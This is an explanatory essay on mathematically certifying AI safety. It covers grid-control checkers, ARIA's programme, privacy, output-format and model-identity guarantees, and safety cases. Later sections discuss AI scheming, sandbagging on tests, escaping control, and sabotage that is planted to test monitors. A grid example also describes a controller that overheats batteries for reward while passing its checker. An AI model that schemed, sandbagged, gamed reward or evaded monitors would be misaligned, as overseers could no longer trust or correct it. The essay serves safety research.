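Controlling a power grid is one of the more promising uses of the framework. Suppose a neural network controls a large set of batteries that help keep a national grid near its normal frequency of 50 hertz. The frequency falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand. The specification is that the frequency always stays between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz.

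A very simple world model could assume that an imbalance of 1,000 megawatts changes the frequency by 0.1 hertz per second, that the imbalance before the batteries respond never exceeds 1,000 megawatts either way, and that the batteries can supply or absorb up to 1,000 megawatts at once. Let x be the current difference from 50 hertz. Let d be the imbalance and u the batteries' contribution, both in thousands of megawatts. One second later, the difference will be

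x + 0.1 × (d + u)

Before each step, a checker tests the network's proposed value of u and accepts it if x + 0.1u is between −0.4 and 0.4. Since d can shift the result by at most 0.1, the next difference is then between −0.5 and 0.5, as the specification requires. If the proposal fails, a backup controller chooses u instead. The backup can always find an acceptable value, because even at x = 0.5 the batteries can absorb 1,000 megawatts and bring x + 0.1u down to 0.4. The frequency therefore stays within its limits, whatever the network proposes.

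The proof doesn't account for batteries running out. If they hold 1,000 megawatt-hours, a constant shortage of 1,000 megawatts will empty them in an hour. The model must therefore include their charge, and either the guarantee covers less than an hour or someone must show that other power stations will take over in time. A realistic model must also account for measurement errors, delays and the capacity of each power line.

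With thousands of such quantities, nobody can work out the safe region by hand. In *Safeguarded AI*, the ARIA programme's thesis of May 2026, Ammann suggests training a second neural network to act as a certificate. For example, this network might assign a number to every state of the grid, and a verifier would then prove that the number always stays below a danger level. Checking such a certificate should be much easier than finding it, though the check must still cover a whole region of states. Switching lines on and off adds to the difficulty. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) explains that methods with theoretical guarantees are hard to apply directly to grids, partly because actions come in so many combinations. For instance, 20 on/off switches have about a million possible combined settings.

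The assumption about the largest imbalance may be the most important. In August 2019, Great Britain lost about 1,900 megawatts of generation after a lightning strike, while the grid operator was holding about 1,000 megawatts in reserve. The frequency fell to 48.8 hertz, and automatic equipment cut off about a million customers to protect the rest of the grid. A valid proof that assumed a maximum imbalance of 1,000 megawatts would not have applied to this event.

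### Physics, biology and missing data

Andrew Dickson, one of the framework's critics, argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers formally verified software for the Perseverance rover's 2021 Mars landing but proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only a fifth of the risk.

Supporters of the framework accept that its guarantees are relative to a model, but reply that the model doesn't have to be exact if it is conservative, meaning that it allows for everything that could happen. Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good defence of the method, but the 2019 power cut shows how hard it can be to know that a model is conservative enough.

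Dickson's second example is biology. He argues that proving a new DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on the human body for years. In 2022, the most advanced cell simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of an exceptionally simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

A modest version of the proposal avoids this problem. Experts could draw up a list of approved sequences, and engineers would only have to prove that the machine makes nothing else. But Dalrymple and colleagues also describe an AI that would verify, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit. Dickson's objection is strong against this version. One reply is that it might be enough to check whether any of a virus's proteins could let it into human cells. This check would block some useful gene therapies, and even its proponents considered it too hard for current technology.

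Dickson also doubts that anyone could collect the data needed to start such a simulation. Mapping about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes. But a conservative model can often work with ranges instead of exact values. The grid's checker needs the frequency and a limit on the imbalance, not a record of which kettles are on. The objection matters most when small details of a body or mind could change the outcome.

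Users may also struggle to tell whether a proof describes the machine they are using. A buyer can check a proof about a DNA synthesiser but may not notice a hidden change to its circuits, and someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine. Cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware would help, but the buyer would then have to trust the hardware. Ammann lists this among the programme's open problems.

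Finally, Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but not with modelling the world, at least until it was too late. The evidence so far partly supports him. AI systems now write very long proofs, but their descriptions of real distributed systems often don't match the code, even though software is much easier to inspect than a power grid or a human body.

### Modelling people conservatively

In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argued, among other things, that nobody can reason formally about the parameters of a large model. Supporters of the guaranteed-safe AI framework largely agree, but the framework doesn't require this, because the verifier can check each output instead. This part of the dispute is therefore mostly a misunderstanding.

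His complaint about scope is harder to answer. He says advocates cite well-understood, closed domains to argue that the method is feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to argue that it is needed. The 2024 paper's examples do include medical diagnosis, household robots and stabilising the climate. Supporters have since said that the method suits fields with a solid scientific basis, such as power grids and supply chains, and is not a promising way to make chatbots safe.

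In a further reply, a participant asked what share of economically valuable work the method could cover, and how anyone could model human psychology conservatively. Nobody in the exchange estimated the share. The method can at least partly cover some work. In a case study in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), an AI writes a program that generates the shape of a wing spar, the main beam inside an aircraft wing. An automatic check accepts only shapes that meet approved geometric rules, and engineers judge whether the design is otherwise adequate.

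The answer to the objection about psychology depends on which human behaviour matters. A self-driving car can make conservative assumptions about pedestrians because people can run only so fast. It will sometimes slow down unnecessarily but can still complete the journey.

There is no similar limit on how people may respond to words. Suppose an AI assistant is about to tell a patient to take two tablets. Under a fully conservative model, the patient could do anything after reading the message, including taking twenty. The verifier must then reject this message, every other message and even silence, because the patient could take twenty tablets in any case. Ammann suggests limiting the probability of harm relative to what would have happened if the system had done nothing. Silence would then pass, but to approve any message the verifier would need a reliable limit on how much the message could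 change the patient's behaviour, and nobody knows how to prove such a limit.

Some supporters would avoid the problem by letting a very capable AI answer only formal questions that have exactly one correct answer. The AI could then give that answer or decline, so it could not hide a message in its choice among correct answers. But most valuable problems have many acceptable solutions, just as many shapes of wing spar meet the rules.

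The disagreements about DNA, missing data and hardware are mainly about feasibility, so better science could settle them. Both sides now doubt that the method can make chatbots safe, so they disagree mostly about how much it can contribute to AI safety without covering chatbots.

### What ARIA has funded and changed

ARIA launched its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024, with Dalrymple as director. One goal was to show that frontier AI could be economically useful in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Another was to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers" that verify its outputs.

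The original plan had separate areas for mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists 22 theory projects, many on mathematical languages for describing uncertain systems. At least seven had closed by September 2026, according to an updated list from ARIA. For applications, ARIA (2024) planned a first phase of £5.4 million and a second of £8.4 million. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams across the UK would work on applications.

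ARIA (2025) also invited bids for an £18 million grant to develop the machine learning, but cancelled the grant. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would probably gain many of the necessary abilities without the programme's help. ARIA moved the money to mathematical tools.

It later dropped the second phase of applications and shifted its focus to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that progress in AI had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous dual-use models might not become openly available. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. This retreat matters because a gatekeeper cannot protect anyone from a model that other people run without one.

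The programme will end in late 2027. ARIA is now inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, while a separate team attacks the results. It has not yet announced the winners of an earlier call for similar work. The approach has a good precedent. In a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, systems with formally verified parts, including a helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers.

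Results from the applications teams are still preliminary. One team interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the process and is developing tools with industrial partners. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* describes a project to coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the British grid. Its researchers explain that grid operators won't adopt learning agents without safety guarantees. In 2026 they published a method for coordinating many devices and showed that data centres could help stabilise the grid's frequency. Neither team has reported a trial in which AI controlled a real grid or supply chain under a proven limit on harm.

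### From the AI to the world model

Dalrymple and colleagues have a good reason to prefer modelling the world to analysing the AI, because the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well, and the same may be true in other fields. As with other runtime checks, a larger or more capable network would not weaken the grid's guarantee, as long as the world model is right.

They also argue that if an AI is dangerous because it can reliably carry out complicated plans, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. This argument is less convincing because an AI needs to predict the results of the plan it chooses, while a verifier needs limits on the results of every plan it might approve. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, points out that models built for prediction usually don't represent the assumptions, causes and operating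 limits that a safety claim depends on. For example, a model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility without being able to show how the risk changes when visibility gets worse during a journey.

The probability that the world model is wrong can also depend on the AI. Suppose the grid model leaves out how rapid charging heats the batteries. A simple controller might never charge them fast enough for this to matter. A more capable one might discover that rapid charging earns more reward. It could then overheat the batteries even though every proposal it makes passes the checker. The problem would not have appeared even in decades of data from the simple controller. Dalrymple and colleagues recognise a similar risk with specifications, which need to be more accurate when the AI is better at optimising.

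The framework therefore moves much of the tradeoff from the AI to the world model and the specification. Engineers can limit what a grid controller can affect, and add battery temperature to the model when they learn it matters. For a general assistant, they would have to model how millions of people might respond to whatever it writes.

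## Which properties can be certified for frontier models today?

Developers can guarantee the format of a frontier model's answers, provide evidence of which model produced them, and put statistical limits on failures that someone can recognise. These properties don't depend on how millions of people will respond to a chatbot, which nobody can predict. For much smaller models, developers can also guarantee that the model reveals little about any one passage of its training text. Nobody can certify that a model is honest, harmless or well-intentioned, so developers rely on written arguments and tests for those properties.

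### Privacy of the training text

Language models sometimes memorise passages from their training data and repeat them to strangers. Differential privacy limits this by limiting how much any one record can affect the trained model. A training procedure T is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible trained models,

Pr[T(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[T(D′) ∈ S] + δ

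Smaller values of ε and δ mean more privacy. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model with an ε of 2 and a δ of about one in ten billion. It was then the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. Each record in its training data is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words.

Since e² is about 7.4, studying the finished model can multiply the odds that a particular sequence was in the training data by at most 7.4, if we ignore the tiny δ. This can raise someone's estimate from 50% to at most 88%, or from 0.1% to at most 0.7%. The limit holds for every method of attack, including those not yet invented.

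Training changes a model's parameters in many small steps, each using a batch of records. To make training private, developers cap how far any single record can push the parameters in one step and add enough random noise to hide a push of that size. They then prove a guarantee for the whole training run by adding up the privacy lost over all the steps. The proof works for a network of any size because it doesn't depend on what the network has learned.

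The noise makes the model worse. Larger batches reduce this effect but need more computation. VaultGemma answered 11% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 40% for Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size. On a set of easy science questions, VaultGemma scored 52% and Gemma 3 1B scored 73%. Google said VaultGemma's overall usefulness was comparable to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

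Better methods could probably close some of this gap, but not all of it. Many facts appear in only a few records, and differential privacy limits what a model can learn from a few records. Vitaly Feldman proved in 2020 that when data contain many rare cases, a learner must memorise some individual records to get close to the best possible accuracy. This tradeoff between a guarantee and performance exists whatever the training method.

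The guarantee is also weaker for information that appears more than once. If someone's address is in ten sequences, its effective ε is 20, and a bound of e^20, or about 485 million, gives no useful protection. Mistakes in the code can invalidate the proof. In 2022, Florian Tramèr and colleagues audited a published training method with a claimed ε of 0.21 and showed that its code did not provide that much privacy.

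VaultGemma has about a thousandth as many parameters as the largest open models. Developers can apply differential privacy to a larger model when they fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller dataset), but the guarantee then covers only that dataset.

### The format of an answer

Software that uses a language model often needs answers in an exact format, such as JSON, and constrained decoding guarantees that format. Before the model picks each token, the software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid answer and sets the probability of all the others to zero. Every answer the model finishes is therefore valid, whatever the prompt, but an answer that reaches the length limit may be incomplete.

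Constrained decoding works with the largest commercial models because it changes only the final choice of token. OpenAI has offered it since August 2024. In OpenAI's tests on complicated formats, a version of GPT-4o using it followed the format every time, while an older GPT-4 model without it did so less than 40% of the time. Constrained decoding usually adds little computation.

Strict output formats can make a model worse at reasoning. In *CRANE* (2025), Debangshu Banerjee and colleagues proved that a transformer that must immediately give one of a fixed set of answers can solve only problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve. Those problems probably don't include some simple tasks, such as deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. A model can solve more problems if it first writes out intermediate steps, but a strict format forbids those steps.

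Strict constrained decoding reduced the model's reasoning ability because it enforced the grammar on text that didn't need the guarantee. One remedy is to let the model write freely until it produces a special marker, then enforce the grammar until it produces a closing marker. On tests of mathematics and logic, this method was up to ten percentage points more accurate than both strict constrained decoding and ordinary generation.

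A valid format guarantees little about an output's content. For example, a format that allows no dose above four tablets gives a real safety guarantee, but four tablets may still be too many for a particular patient.

### Which model produced an answer

A company could test one model and then serve another, perhaps a cheaper one, so users and regulators have reason to want evidence of which model produced an answer. The company can first publish a cryptographic hash of the model's parameters, a short code that changes if any parameter does.

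With hardware attestation, the processor computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a secret key built in by the manufacturer. The user checks the signature and compares the hash with the published one. In a 2024 benchmark on Nvidia's H100 chips, running models in the chips' protected mode slowed typical requests by less than 7%, and the slowdown was close to zero for a 70-billion-parameter model.

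The user has to trust that nobody has extracted the signing key. In October 2025, researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to read data on its way to a computer's memory. They extracted signing keys from Intel and AMD systems and used them to undermine Nvidia's attestation. The attack requires physical access to the machine, but the company that runs the data centre has that access and is also the party with a motive to cheat.

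A zero-knowledge proof of inference doesn't rely on trusted hardware. It shows that an answer came from the model with the published hash, without revealing the parameters. Such proofs can be short because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Suppose someone claims that multiplying two large grids of numbers, A and B, gives C. We can pick a random list of numbers r and check whether

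A × (B × r) = C × r

If C is wrong, this check will almost certainly detect the error. For grids with 10,000 rows and columns, it takes about 300 million multiplications, while computing A × B the ordinary way takes a trillion. Proofs of inference use more elaborate random checks of this kind for every layer of the network.

In *zkLLM* (2024), Haochen Sun and colleagues proved that a complete run of a language model with 13 billion parameters was computed correctly. Each proof took almost 15 minutes to produce and was smaller than 200 kilobytes. The same run without a proof takes less than a second on similar hardware, so the proof multiplies the computation by roughly a thousand or more. That overhead may be acceptable for an occasional audit, but it is too high for a service that handles a billion requests a day.

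The company can use less computation by recording a compact fingerprint of the network's internal values while the network generates text. An auditor can then recompute the values and compare them, but only if the company shares the model's parameters. Jack Min Ong and colleagues reported in 2025 that their version, TOPLOC, detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision in their tests. A match is strong evidence, but not proof, that the company ran the model it claims.

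None of these methods shows that the model's answer is correct or safe, but they can support other guarantees by showing that the deployed model is the one that was tested.

### Limits on specified failures

Anyone who can query a model and recognise a failure can use the rule of three to put an upper bound on how often it occurs, as long as the tests resemble real use. Conformal prediction is a related method that changes the answers until they meet a chosen error rate. Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto applied it to false statements in 2024. Their software splits an answer into separate claims, gives each a confidence score and deletes those below a threshold.

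To set the threshold, they use questions for which people have already marked each claim in the model's answer as true or false. For each question, they find the lowest threshold that removes every false claim. Suppose they have 99 such questions and choose the 90th lowest of these thresholds. If a new question comes from the same source, the threshold it needs is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the chosen threshold has at least a 90% chance of removing every false claim from the answer.

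Mohri and Hashimoto guaranteed that 80% to 90% of answers would contain no false claims while keeping most of the original text. Their method deletes some true claims along with the false ones. Guaranteeing an error rate of one in a million would require far more labeled questions, at least 999,999, and the method might delete almost everything the model writes.

### The software that serves the model

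The programs that run a frontier model for its users are ordinary software, so developers can in principle prove things about them. Such proofs matter because many customers' requests may pass through the same processor at once. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a new ARIA-funded project with researchers at Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL. It aims to build software for serving language models and to provide machine-checked proofs that the software is correct. The risks it targets include attacks that make the service unavailable and failures that expose one customer's data to another.

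Gekker and colleagues argue that each such proof removes a class of weaknesses that an AI agent might exploit. That seems right for isolation between customers, which has a fairly clear specification. However, the proof would not limit what the model can tell the customer who asked.

The table summarises the position for properties of the model and its answers.

| Property | Strength of guarantee | Demonstrated on | Cost | Main assumptions |
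|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy of each training sequence | Proof | 1 billion parameters | Large loss of quality, more computation | Correct code; private text isn't repeated |
| Output format | Holds for every finished answer | Commercial frontier models | Small if the model can reason freely first | Correct decoding software |
| Model identity, by attestation | Signed hardware report | 70 billion parameters | Usually under 7% slower | Nobody has extracted the key |
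| Model identity, by zero-knowledge proof | Cryptographic proof | 13 billion parameters | Roughly 1,000 times the computation or more | Standard cryptographic assumptions |
| Rate of a specified failure | Statistical | Any model one can query | Many tests; sometimes deleted content | Tests resemble real use; reliable judging |
| Honesty, harmlessness, good intentions | None | – | – | Nobody has a specification |

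### Why nobody can certify honesty

The computation needed for verification and the lack of a specification are separate obstacles. For example, one could require that no prompt of up to 1,000 tokens makes a model assign more than a 1% probability to one particular dangerous sentence. This requirement is precise, but nobody can verify it for a frontier model, because there are far too many prompts to try and the best verification tools still fail on many questions about transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters. Faster verification would be enough to certify a model that meets this requirement.

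Honesty can't be certified for frontier models today. To lie is to assert something you believe is false, so checking a model for lies would require a way to read its beliefs from its internal numbers, and there is no accepted way to do that. Checking whether its statements are true isn't a substitute, because an honest model can be mistaken, and it's possible for a dishonest model to mislead people using only true statements.

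Harmlessness depends on what people do with an answer, which may not be known when the model gives it. Whether a model has good intentions depends on what it would do in situations that haven't happened yet, such as a real opportunity to escape control. A developer could define a precise substitute for either property, but proving that a model satisfies the substitute would be useful only to the extent that it matches the original, and nobody knows how to prove that match.

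*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to how developers make these models. Engineers design an aircraft controller to meet a specification, but AI developers train a model on a simple objective, such as predicting the next token, and find out afterwards what it can do, so there is never a full specification of its behaviour.

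### Arguments in place of proofs

Developers have started to write safety cases instead. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The aviation and nuclear industries have long used them. The evidence can include mathematical proofs, test results, expert opinion and records of past use.

Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The argument has two steps:

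1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need to be as good at avoiding detection as the most skilled people. It would also need basic situational awareness, which means knowing what it is and how people are using it.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

The evidence for the second step is the model's performance on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. A model that can't scheme successfully doesn't pose this particular danger whatever its goals, so the argument has the advantage of not needing to show that those goals are good.

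*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports six outside reviewers' assessment, which took about four person-months. It praises the safety case as unusually explicit but identifies important gaps. The safety case didn't define "severe harm" or make clear whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory. It also covered internal use without specifying whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

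The reviewers also disputed the first step. DeepMind had argued that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at hiding what they do, so an AI under similar oversight couldn't either. The reviewers' best counterexample is the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Losses in the UK alone were at least about $2 billion, though nobody had hidden anything. Their other main example, a 2012 trading error that cost Knight Capital more than $460 million, is weaker because they define severe harm as losses above $1 billion or large numbers of casualties.

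On the second step, the reviewers judged that the test results moderately support the claim that the model does badly on these particular tests, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the abilities in real use. One reason for the weaker support is that DeepMind hadn't ruled out sandbagging, which is deliberately doing badly on a test. The reviewers think behavioural tests alone can never be enough for a decision with such high stakes.

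The reviewers judged the case by the standard for deploying a model, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a deployment or had meant it only as research. Some of their criticism of missing documents is therefore a little harsh, but the doubts about the two steps apply either way.

Another of the reviewers' objections matters more for future models. The argument depends on models lacking abilities such as situational awareness, which developers are working to increase because they make models more useful. This kind of safety case therefore gets weaker as models get more capable, and eventually fails. The developer then has to argue that it can catch a scheming model, or that the model isn't inclined to scheme, and both are harder to show. The reviewers therefore want developers to specify in each safety case what would invalidate it.

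NIST (2026), the US standards agency, draws a similar lesson about security. It presents a proof modelled on Gödel's incompleteness theorems as a reason for developers to keep monitoring and updating AI systems. The advice is sensible even without the proof, since a model's users, tools and attackers all change after release.

Bengio and colleagues warned in the *International AI Safety Report* that reliable testing before release had become harder. The report describes using several layers of safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. Three layers that each miss 1% of attacks let only one in a million through if their failures are independent, but up to 1% if they share a blind spot. A safety case that relies on layers therefore needs evidence that they fail independently.

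### Who can check the argument

A safety case is harder to check than a certificate, because readers must judge whether the evidence is relevant and complete, and the developer usually holds most of it. Brundage et al. (2026) conclude that outsiders cannot reliably tell whether leading developers' safety and security claims are accurate. The Federation of American Scientists, in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026), points out that these claims still depend entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors they choose.

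Even assessors with good access can't always share what they find. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the evaluation group METR's main conclusions about how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that the redactions existed and which findings depended on the redacted evidence, though readers still have to trust its judgement of evidence they can't see.

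Companies that build products with a frontier model would benefit from a safety case for the model, to use as one component of their own, but developers don't currently provide these. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, give the example of a fictional robot maker that wants to use an AI agent to write its code. They also warn that a safety case used to show that its writers understood the system, but one written by an AI can look coherent even though nobody at the company understands the risks.

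### Limits on capability that depend on safeguards

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Leading developers would agree on the limits and have to show that their safeguards work before crossing each one, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026). The limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve.

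The plan needs a measure of capability, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity. If a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss, which developers already track during the first stage of training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure of capability.

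Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but had reservations about using loss as a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss can have very different abilities.

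A combination of measures might solve this problem with measuring capability. Deciding what would count as adequate safeguards is harder. Pachocki's version would require developers to reach a milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Nobody could meet a milestone that required proof of good intentions, so the milestone would have to concern something people can specify.

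Monitoring is the most promising candidate for certification. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its own risk assessors have. A developer could prove that every action an agent takes goes through a monitor and that the agent can't change the records. Attestation could show that the developer is running the same software the proof covers. Evaluators could plant acts of sabotage among the agent's ordinary work to measure how often the monitor misses them. If the monitor caught 300 out of 300 independent attempts, they could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1% of attempts of that kind.

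The last step is the weakest, because real sabotage may not resemble what the evaluators plant. People can write realistic sabotage attempts for a model whose abilities are close to their own, but for a far more capable model they would have to imagine methods they might not recognise, or ask another AI system to invent them and trust that it did its best. A monitoring test would therefore be least convincing for the models that OpenAI's limits are meant for.
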